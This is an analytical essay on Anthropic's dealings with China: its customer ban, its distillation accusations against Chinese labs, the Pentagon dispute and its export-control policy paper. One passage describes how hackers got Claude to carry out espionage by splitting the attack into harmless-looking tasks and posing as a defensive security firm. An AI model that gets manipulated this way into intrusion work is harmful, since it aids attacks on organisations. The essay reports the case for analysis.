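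Yao had the wording essentially right. The announcement refers to "adversarial nations like China" in a sentence about companies from restricted regions. But he said the statement was only about 40 percent of his reason for leaving. He said the rest was more complicated, and that he could not explain most of it because it involved internal information. He also believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement.

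China was therefore only part of why Yao resigned. His new employer doesn't offer its Gemini models in mainland China either, so he evidently minded Anthropic's language more than its refusal to sell. Still, Anthropic could have written the same rule without the phrase that helped to drive him away. American AI companies depend on researchers from China, and the revenue estimate didn't account for losing them.

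### Discrimination or security

The charge of discrimination can mean several things. It is wrong if it means that the rule sorts people by nationality or ethnicity, because the rule depends on who controls their employer. A Chinese citizen at a bank in Amsterdam may use Claude at work, but a Dutch citizen at ByteDance's office there may not.

Liang and Hu's charge that the rule is ideological has more merit. Anthropic justified the rule by citing authoritarian control, but it sells Claude in one-party Vietnam and in the Gulf monarchies. Two days before the ban, it announced a funding round that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. These dealings would be hard to explain if authoritarian government were enough to disqualify a customer. The rule makes more sense as a restriction on rivals of the United States, of which China is the most important in AI. One can defend such a restriction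 on security grounds, but Chinese critics are then entitled to say that authoritarianism is only part of the reason for it.

The legal argument for the ban is stronger than its critics allowed. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, though lawyers disagree about how far it reaches, particularly for subsidiaries abroad. American law can also compel companies to hand over data, sometimes in secret. But an American company can fight the government in court and in public, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock an iPhone. Alibaba would be very unlikely to challenge China's Ministry of State Security in this way.

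Even if the premise is right, the rule does little to prevent military use. An army research institute that wants Claude needs only a few accounts, and the past year suggests it could get them. The rule is more useful against distillation, which takes millions of exchanges, because a large corporate account could once have supplied them without attracting attention. But the distillation campaign that Anthropic later linked to Alibaba used thousands of fake accounts, which an ownership test cannot catch. The benefit also depends on other companies adopting similar rules, and in July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier developer with one.

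The rule covers many people with no connection to the Chinese state. Geely, a private carmaker in Hangzhou, owns most of Volvo Cars, and Tencent owns Riot Games, a video game studio in Los Angeles. On a plain reading, the rule bars Swedish engineers and American game designers from using Claude because of who owns their employers. It is unclear whether Anthropic has enforced it against either company. The announcement mentions no exemption for subsidiaries that could show they keep their data and software separate from their parent companies.

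Anthropic would answer that it cannot investigate every subsidiary, and that good intentions at Volvo would not help if Beijing pressured Geely. A fixed ownership threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute. This is a fair defence of a simple rule, and the harm to any one engineer is limited because OpenAI and others sell similar tools. But the availability of those tools also means that the rule does little to hold back a Chinese group. A process for granting exceptions would have taken Anthropic little effort and made the charge of discrimination much harder to sustain.

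The later enforcement is harder to defend on these terms. Identity documents show a person's nationality, which is irrelevant under the ownership rule, and Osawa reported that the checks put Chinese founders' access at risk. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had recently blocked users who travel to mainland China or Hong Kong, even though such users may have no Chinese employer.

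The same article, citing Bloomberg, reported that institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong could not buy shares in Anthropic's flotation. Several banks had turned away the orders, citing American rules on defence trade. Underwriters had done the same when SpaceX went public, which suggests the exclusion was not specific to Anthropic. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for the flotation lists as a risk that Washington might one day restrict it from serving customers linked to China. Anthropic had already turned away most of those customers itself.

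## Anthropic's accusations against Chinese actors and its dispute with the Pentagon

Within weeks of banning Chinese-controlled customers in September 2025, Anthropic caught hackers using Claude to spy and concluded that they worked for the Chinese state. Over the following year, it accused four Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a huge scale. During that year, it also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and the Trump administration gave it a label previously reserved for companies like Huawei. Chinese commentators who saw Anthropic as an arm of the US government then had to explain why the administration was punishing it.

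### The hacking claim and the Davos remark

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, the hackers tried to break into about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then searched for valuable databases, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected login details and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

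Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. But it did not name the victims and, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out, it did not explain how it had identified the hackers. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the West, where Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, The Stack reported.

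Beijing replied the next day, when a Bloomberg reporter raised the claim at the foreign ministry's briefing. Spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, as Guo Jiakun had in September. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), he called the accusation groundless, said that China fights hacking in accordance with the law, and rejected smears "under the pretext of cybersecurity". He was right that Anthropic had published no evidence linking the hackers to the state. But Chinese spokespeople have also rejected American indictments that named individual officers, so his denial is weak evidence about whether the state was involved in this case.

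In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei told Bloomberg that letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". No Chinese ministry or Party newspaper seems to have replied prominently to the remark, though Chinese readers saw the comparison in Wallstreetcn's translation of *The Adolescence of Technology*. Officials may have ignored it because Amodei was losing the argument in Washington, and Beijing had little to gain from a quarrel with him.

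### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (only about 1 percent) to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

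The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at writing code, using software tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would teach another model the method as well as the answer. Some requests asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its models to steer conversations away from such subjects. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

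The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic conceded that distillation is a common and legitimate way to make smaller versions of one's own models. On safety, it argued that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. It said foreign laboratories could pass the unprotected abilities to their countries' armies, spies and police, and if they released the models openly, no government could control how those abilities spread.

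The safety argument is partly right, because a model that learns to program from Claude's answers does not automatically learn what Claude would refuse to do. But the model's safety depends mainly on what its maker does next, and a Chinese company could just as easily leave the safeguards out of a model it had built entirely by itself. The argument is therefore about how fast China advances, since distillation makes the danger arrive sooner.

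Anthropic also used the accusations to defend export controls. It argued that people had wrongly taken China's rapid progress as proof that the controls didn't work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It also said that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, which was another reason to restrict them. This was Anthropic's answer to the question DeepSeek had raised a year earlier about whether the controls worked, but the February figures fit it better for some companies than for others. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, whereas it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Well-chosen examples late in training matter far more than their number suggests, but it is hard to believe that so few exchanges explain much of DeepSeek's success. On the same assumption, MiniMax would have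 collected 26 billion tokens, which is much more likely to have made a difference.

### From the White House memo to the Alibaba letter

Anthropic had asked for a coordinated response and got one within two months. In early April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its embassies to raise the matter with other governments. On 24 April, Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

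Anthropic made its largest accusation on 10 June, in a letter to the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer might make as many, so Anthropic could hardly have spotted the campaign by looking at one account at a time.

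The letter warned that distillation would help China match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It asked for penalties against companies that distil without permission, and for clearer antitrust rules to let American laboratories share more information. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic presented the campaign as defying the Kratsios memo, though by Anthropic's own dates the campaign started the day before the memo. Alibaba declined to comment. Anthropic had a commercial reason to complain, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap imitations of Claude could take its customers.

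American officials then accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. China's commerce ministry gave a longer answer than any the foreign ministry had offered. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The spokesperson argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that some were already among the best in the world. The spokesperson also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to open Chinese ones.

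The argument about timing is somewhat persuasive in Moonshot's case. American agencies later alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had disabled that model worldwide in mid-June, after the US Commerce Department restricted it, so Moonshot may have had little time to collect the data. But MiniMax had needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model, and a short gap between releases does not rule out distillation.

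### The September advisory and Beijing's reply

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies considered distillation the core of the companies' strategy and listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used.

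The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies offered this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated anything. The agencies also repeated Anthropic's account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, so their advisory was not entirely independent of the companies whose complaints it supported.

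Some of the details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld, the campaign that supplied data for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 drew on Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. All of these came out after the original V3 and R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data, but DeepSeek published that figure in December 2024, before most of those models existed.

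Beijing answered twice on 9 September. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral practice by which models learn from one another, and accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power. The spokesperson offered "constructive and professional discussions" in the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold, but said China would "take resolute countermeasures", which the ministry has the power to impose, if Washington acted against Chinese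 companies.

The ministry denied the accusation and defended the practice in the same statement. The two positions are consistent if the argument is that what the Chinese companies did was ordinary and therefore not theft. But the American complaint was about tens of thousands of false accounts, and neither ministry is reported to have said whether the companies used them.

In the *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies were specific about models and methods, but the public has to take their word, and Anthropic's, for what the account records contain. Even so, the accusations are probably broadly true, because Anthropic and OpenAI both described similar conduct and Chinese companies had an obvious reason to want data from models they could not buy.

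### The hypocrisy charge

Chinese commentators repeatedly used the idiom "a thief crying thief", according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. A column on Guancha, the nationalist news site, argued that Anthropic had trained Claude on text scraped from the internet without permission, then called for government help when others learned from Claude. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, jokingly asked how anyone dared steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), the fullest Chinese statement of the case, repeated his joke.

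Part of the charge is that everyone distils, including Americans. Fudan University cited Alpaca and Vicuna, models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It also claimed that American companies distil Chinese models, and gave the example of Cursor's coding model, Composer 2. Developers discovered that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the company had not disclosed at first.

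The usual reply is that it matters how the companies gained access to the models. Just Security emphasised that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's restrictions, and that the three companies had used fraudulent accounts to access Claude. The September advisory likewise accepts distillation as a technique but objects to its use in violation of a company's terms.

On this point the American companies have the better argument. Moonshot published the weights of K2.5 for others to build on, and Cursor built on them, which is not distillation. Americans who did distill Chinese models often had permission, since DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows it. Anthropic, by contrast, had refused to sell to the Chinese companies at all. Cursor deserved its embarrassment for not crediting Moonshot, but it did not need fake accounts to use K2.5.

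The other complaint, about copying human work, is harder to answer. Authors accused Anthropic of downloading about seven million pirated books in the case it settled for $1.5 billion. A California court held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims over the pirated copies go ahead. The distinction about access works against Anthropic in this case, because it too had allegedly obtained material in a way the owners had not allowed. The Chinese companies seem to have paid for some of what they took. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and the agencies described premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

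So Anthropic is in a weak position to complain about taking other people's work without consent. Its accusations could still be true and the security risk could still be real, and none of this excuses the false accounts. Calling distillation "theft" also overstates how clear the law is. Fudan University noted that there was no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, although breaking a company's terms of service is a simpler legal question.

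Fudan University's best argument was that distillation can explain only part of Chinese companies' progress. Another model may learn to solve similar problems from Claude's answers, but those answers don't show how to design an efficient model, and DeepSeek had published original methods for reducing the computing power needed to process long texts. Chinese companies may have both copied and innovated. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ignored this possibility on the day of the advisory, when he said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us".

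Anthropic had boasted of tracing requests to individual researchers. Guancha's column called this the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI, because it showed how closely the owner of a closed model can watch its users. ChinaTalk found the argument "a bit presumptuous", since companies with open models also sell access through their own servers and can watch customers there. But a customer can run an open model privately, which is impossible with Claude. The September advisory strengthened the column's point by recommending that AI companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. A legitimate heavy user whom Anthropic wrongly suspected might never find out.

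### How China saw the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic published its February accusations on the day Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, summoned the company to the Pentagon. The department had offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each in July 2025. In talks on renewing Anthropic's contract, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that law and policy already prohibited such uses and that a private company should have no veto over national security decisions.

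On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk. A month later Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures with a preliminary injunction, citing possible violations of the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The most common reaction on Chinese social media was amusement that the US government was now treating Anthropic like Huawei, after Anthropic had done more than any other American AI company to present China as a threat. The technology site 36Kr argued that Anthropic had timed its distillation accusations to invoke the China threat and win its argument with the Pentagon. The timing is consistent with that claim, but OpenAI brought similar complaints to Congress that month without being in such a dispute. If Anthropic did hope to soften Hegseth's position, it had failed within four days.

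Other writers took Anthropic's refusal more seriously. Xinzhi Observatory, another column on Guancha, argued that Amodei fundamentally worries that very capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, and that this belief explains how his company treated both China and the Pentagon. The writer thought Anthropic had taken part in America's campaign against Chinese technology but "draws red lines in both directions". This summary of Amodei is fairer than most in Chinese commentary, but it omits that he worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. His two red lines would still have let the Pentagon use Claude in a great many ways, while he wanted China's military not to use it at all.

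The business site TMTPost sounded almost sorry for Anthropic, writing that such idealists were destined to end up under "the wheels of power". According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers thought China had settled years ago whether an AI company could set limits on military use, since nobody there had ever pretended that it could. They presented this contrast as a sign of American disorder, but it also supports Anthropic's main reason for distrusting Chinese companies, which is that they cannot refuse their government. A user of PTT, a forum in Taiwan, where such criticism is safer, asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the Chinese army how it could use his models.

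*Beijing Review*, a state-run English-language weekly, used the dispute to support China's official line. In *AI Crossroads*, Wang (2026), of the Shanghai Institute of American Studies, wrote that many saw it as "technological ethics being overridden by political power". He thought Washington praised technology as open and innovative when it served national power, but resorted to political pressure when ethics got in the way. He called this technological hegemony, an official Chinese phrase. The article presents Anthropic as a responsible company and a victim, without mentioning its ban on Chinese-controlled customers or its accusations against DeepSeek.

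Wang's reading is partly right, because the government did try to punish a company for its ethical limits. But he reported the injunction without considering what it meant for his argument. A private company had persuaded a judge to stop the president and the secretary of war, at least temporarily, from carrying out their threats. Amodei has this kind of restraint on government in mind when he says it matters which political system leads in AI. However, the case also showed how readily an elected administration would use its power to get AI without ethical limits, and Amodei's argument depends on democracies behaving better than that.

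The dispute with the Pentagon seems to have made some Chinese commentators less certain that Anthropic acts for Washington, but it had little visible effect on official opinion. At the end of August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, accused Anthropic of bad behaviour, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later, *Global Times* called Amodei's plan for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported.

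This is more consistent than it looks. When Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled customers, Liang and Hu left open whether it was following its own convictions or giving in to political pressure. Since it was willing to defy the Pentagon, it was probably following its own convictions, which is hardly reassuring to Beijing. The dispute also did not stop Anthropic from seeking the administration's help against China. In its June letter to the senators, it supported its case against Alibaba by pointing out that the Pentagon had just blacklisted the company.

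## Anthropic's May 2026 paper on keeping a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic published a policy paper asking Washington for tighter export controls on 14 May 2026, while Donald Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. It was the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, travelled with him. During the visit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

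### Two versions of 2028

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and described two scenarios for that year, depending on what American policymakers did in 2026.

In the paper's first scenario, the gaps in the export controls are closed. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, the lead is growing, and every leading laboratory is in the United States. When one of these laboratories releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most countries run their economies on American AI, and Chinese AI companies have hardly any foreign customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". New allies bring new markets, which strengthen the American lead.

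In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but Beijing adopts them faster across the economy and the armed forces, so it gains more from slightly worse models. Chinese hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to poorer countries from data centres full of older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it meets part of its own demand with American ones.

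The second scenario is close to the situation in May 2026, when Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". Anthropic was therefore asking for policies that would roughly double or triple the lead within two years. It thought this "may be possible" but gave no calculation for the range of 12 to 24 months. The upper end matches the largest lead Amodei thought feasible in early 2025.

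Amodei had wanted to use part of such a lead to make AI systems safe, but nobody does this in the paper's first scenario. The lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules, while American laboratories go on releasing stronger models. The paper's more modest safety argument is that in a close race, companies rush out products and governments hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, but a lead over China would not ease the race among American companies. It might also make Chinese laboratories less careful, because a company 18 months behind has more reason to neglect safety than one that has nearly caught up.

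Chinese laboratories were already less careful by the measures Anthropic cited. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

### The compute gap and three policies

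Anthropic based its hope for a larger lead on computing power. It cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which estimated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Huawei's output can grow even as its percentage falls. If Nvidia's output triples between the two years, Huawei's share can drop from 4 to 2 percent while its own output grows by half. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and any American chips that China obtains, and Nvidia sells to the whole world. The paper's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector with stricter controls is a better guide to the gap between the countries.

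Anthropic largely blamed distillation and loopholes in the controls for Chinese models staying close despite this gap. As examples of the loopholes, it cited federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others had diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls did not prevent such training because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use. Fudan University gave more credit to Chinese engineering, and noted that in March 2026 the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes.

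Anthropic recommended three policies:

1. Tighten controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
2. Make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal, punish it, and help American laboratories share information about it.
3. Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on it before Chinese companies can win them over.

The second policy partly depends on the first, because a laboratory needs a good deal of compute to learn from another company's model.

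Beijing's conduct does not fit the paper's argument about chips well. Eleven days after the paper, Fudan University reported that Nvidia had yet to deliver any H200s. The American terms gave Washington a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. China was also wary of building important computing infrastructure on an unreliable supply. Chinese companies wanted the chips badly, and Anthropic quoted an executive at one of them who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". But a government that expected the next two years to settle the balance of power would probably have taken 750,000 chips on almost any terms. Beijing seems to have cared more about its own chip industry, which suggests that it did not share Anthropic's timetable.

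### The Party and the people

Anthropic wrote that it focused on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime was as able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It said it did not want to undermine "the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people", whom it respected deeply. Much of its argument concerns harm to people in China. The police in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic feared that AI would remove that limit on their power.

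The distinction has some substance, but the policies can't make it, since a limit on chips affects a hospital in Chengdu as well as the Ministry of State Security. In the first scenario, AI transforms American healthcare and life sciences while China waits a year or two for anything similar. Anthropic did not repeat Amodei's earlier idea of renting models to Chinese users for medical research, and its own ban was now an obstacle to doing so. It did have a reason not to exempt private companies, because the Chinese military was already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

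The first scenario also goes well beyond the purely military aim that Amodei stated in his footnote to the DeepSeek essay. If Chinese companies could sell AI only to a few autocracies, the United States would dominate commercially too, and Chinese readers could easily see this in the paper.

### Replies in the science ministry's newspaper

*Science and Technology Daily* replied twice in English, first on 20 May in three sentences. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang and Hu (2026) wrote that the "well-crafted statements" in Anthropic's paper were meant to protect the company's commercial interests, and that true high-tech companies despise attempts to suppress their foreign peers.

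Ten days later, Hu Dingkun returned to the subject with Liang Yilian in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026). They called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it recommended ways to slow China down when it could have called for dialogue. They also thought Anthropic was "outside its lane" in advising the government on containing China. Anthropic was a technology company, but in March and April it had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000.

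The paper came out in the week of the summit, while Congress was debating chip controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* judged that the date was no coincidence. If Anthropic feared that Trump would trade chips for other concessions, that week was the obvious time to object. The paper did not visibly harm the talks, since the two governments still agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The American negotiator, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, said at the time that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", which was also Anthropic's view.

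The complaint that Anthropic is speaking outside its field is also weak. Companies often advise governments on trade, including Nvidia, which takes the opposite side on this question. An AI lab knows a lot about what compute can do but less about military balances and Chinese politics, so it seems reasonable for it to hire analysts who study them.

Liang and Hu mainly accused Anthropic of wanting to look better by belittling Chinese companies, use the state to weaken its competitors, and win customers abroad. They attributed all this to anxiety about prices and advised Anthropic to charge less. Citing the benchmarking company Morph, they wrote that 50 million tokens from Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as from comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as from DeepSeek's.

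They reached this charge by "setting aside the merits of these proposals". They did not dispute the Huawei figures or the account of smuggling. Their summary of the second scenario mentioned China's strength in applying AI but not automated repression. Their column did not tell English-language readers that Anthropic had distinguished the Party from the people, or what it accused the Party of doing. Wallstreetcn's editors had made a similar omission from *The Adolescence of Technology*.

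Anthropic had used the same kind of argument in its paper, dismissing Chinese claims that export controls are futile because they came mostly from officials and state media "likely angling to influence US policymakers". They may well have had that motive, but their claims could still be correct.

### Fudan's analysis and the ministry's silence

Three research assistants at Fudan University wrote a calmer analysis, which gave the paper only two sentences. They described it as one of several sources of pressure in Washington for tighter chip controls, along with the White House memo on distillation and a House bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. They thought American debate was stuck in a "binary logic" of keeping dominance and stopping China from catching up. But they saw the H200 approvals as a sign that actual policy was moving towards selective sales, and so distinguished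 what Anthropic wanted from what the Trump administration wanted.

No Chinese ministry seems to have answered the paper. No reporter raised it when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took questions after its release, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026* and the transcripts for 18 and 19 May. When asked about American semiconductor controls on 15 May, he said only that China had made its position clear many times. On 19 May he described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together. The ministry had just agreed to talks and had little reason to criticize a company, but in September it rebuked Amodei, ABC News reported. Discussion of the paper by ordinary Chinese users is also hard to find.

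The most detailed rebuttal came from Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI, a political scientist in Washington. Anthropic had claimed that a regime could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding's research found that armies took decades to absorb electricity, mostly in communications and logistics. He also doubted that China would be quicker to adopt AI, since its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. If AI changes national power over ten years or more, controls that push China to build its own chips could do America more harm than good.

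Ding was less fair when he mocked Anthropic for moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2026 to 2028. The paper expected such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027. He conceded that a Chinese laboratory with a model as good at hacking as Mythos might have to tell the government about the software vulnerabilities it found, because Chinese rules require companies to report them. He also pointed out that tighter controls could undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic wanted, particularly if governments came to rely on features built into chips to check that each side was keeping an agreement.

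### The commercial motive charge at its strongest

Liang and Hu could have made the charge much stronger. Claude is expensive, and its customers were complaining about the cost. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quoted Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential". Rogers thought some open models were just as good. According to Fudan University, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, and since the model's weights are public, any company can host it and compete on price. A laboratory that has spent billions of dollars training a model can't recover that money if a model nearly as good is available for very little.

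All three policies that Anthropic proposes would help with this problem. Chinese laboratories would produce weaker models if they had less compute, and they would lose a cheap way to copy stronger ones if they could not use distillation. The government would help Anthropic win foreign customers by promoting exports, and none of these policies would cost the company much.

Anthropic was also about to ask investors for money. It filed confidentially for a stock market flotation on 1 June, 18 days after the paper, having just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. These figures come from Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which is about *When AI Builds Itself*, a 4 June report in which Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Fudan's researchers observed that safety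 distinguishes Anthropic's brand, and that warnings about powerful AI also advertise a company that builds it. The same reasoning fits the May paper, since investors would pay more for a company whose cheapest rivals were two years behind.

Some Americans made a similar charge. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that laboratories with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, found the list of non-signers "far more interesting" than the list of signers, The Next Web reported. *Global Times* was still accusing Anthropic of commercial motives in September, in an article that People's Daily Online carried as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted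 AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

### Why the motive does not settle the argument

Even if all of this is true, an interest in an argument doesn't refute it. The way to test the argument is to check its facts, and whether Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia doesn't depend on who quotes the figure. The same objection would also apply to Nvidia's case against the export controls. Nvidia has a great deal to gain from their repeal, since China's share of its revenue has reportedly fallen from over 20 percent to about 5 percent.

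Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to be more suspicious of the parts of the paper that readers can't check. Outsiders can check Huawei's production plans and test DeepSeek's safeguards, but they can't inspect the account records behind Anthropic's claims about distillation or see which estimates its staff decided not to cite.

### What would separate motive from conviction

The best evidence about motive comes from cases where conviction and profit conflict. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers is one such case, because it cost the company revenue. A cynic could reply that the ban was a cheap way to win favour in Washington.

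Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was probably more expensive. Fudan University noted Anthropic's claim in court that the government's retaliation would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but treated the refusal as part of the company's branding. On that reading, nothing could count in Anthropic's favour, because any profitable policy can be put down to greed and any costly one to branding. Amodei's defence of export controls has the same fault, because he could maintain it whether Chinese models fell behind or caught up. Still, the Pentagon dispute shows only that Anthropic will lose money for some of its principles, and provides little evidence about whether commercial interest shaped its views on China.

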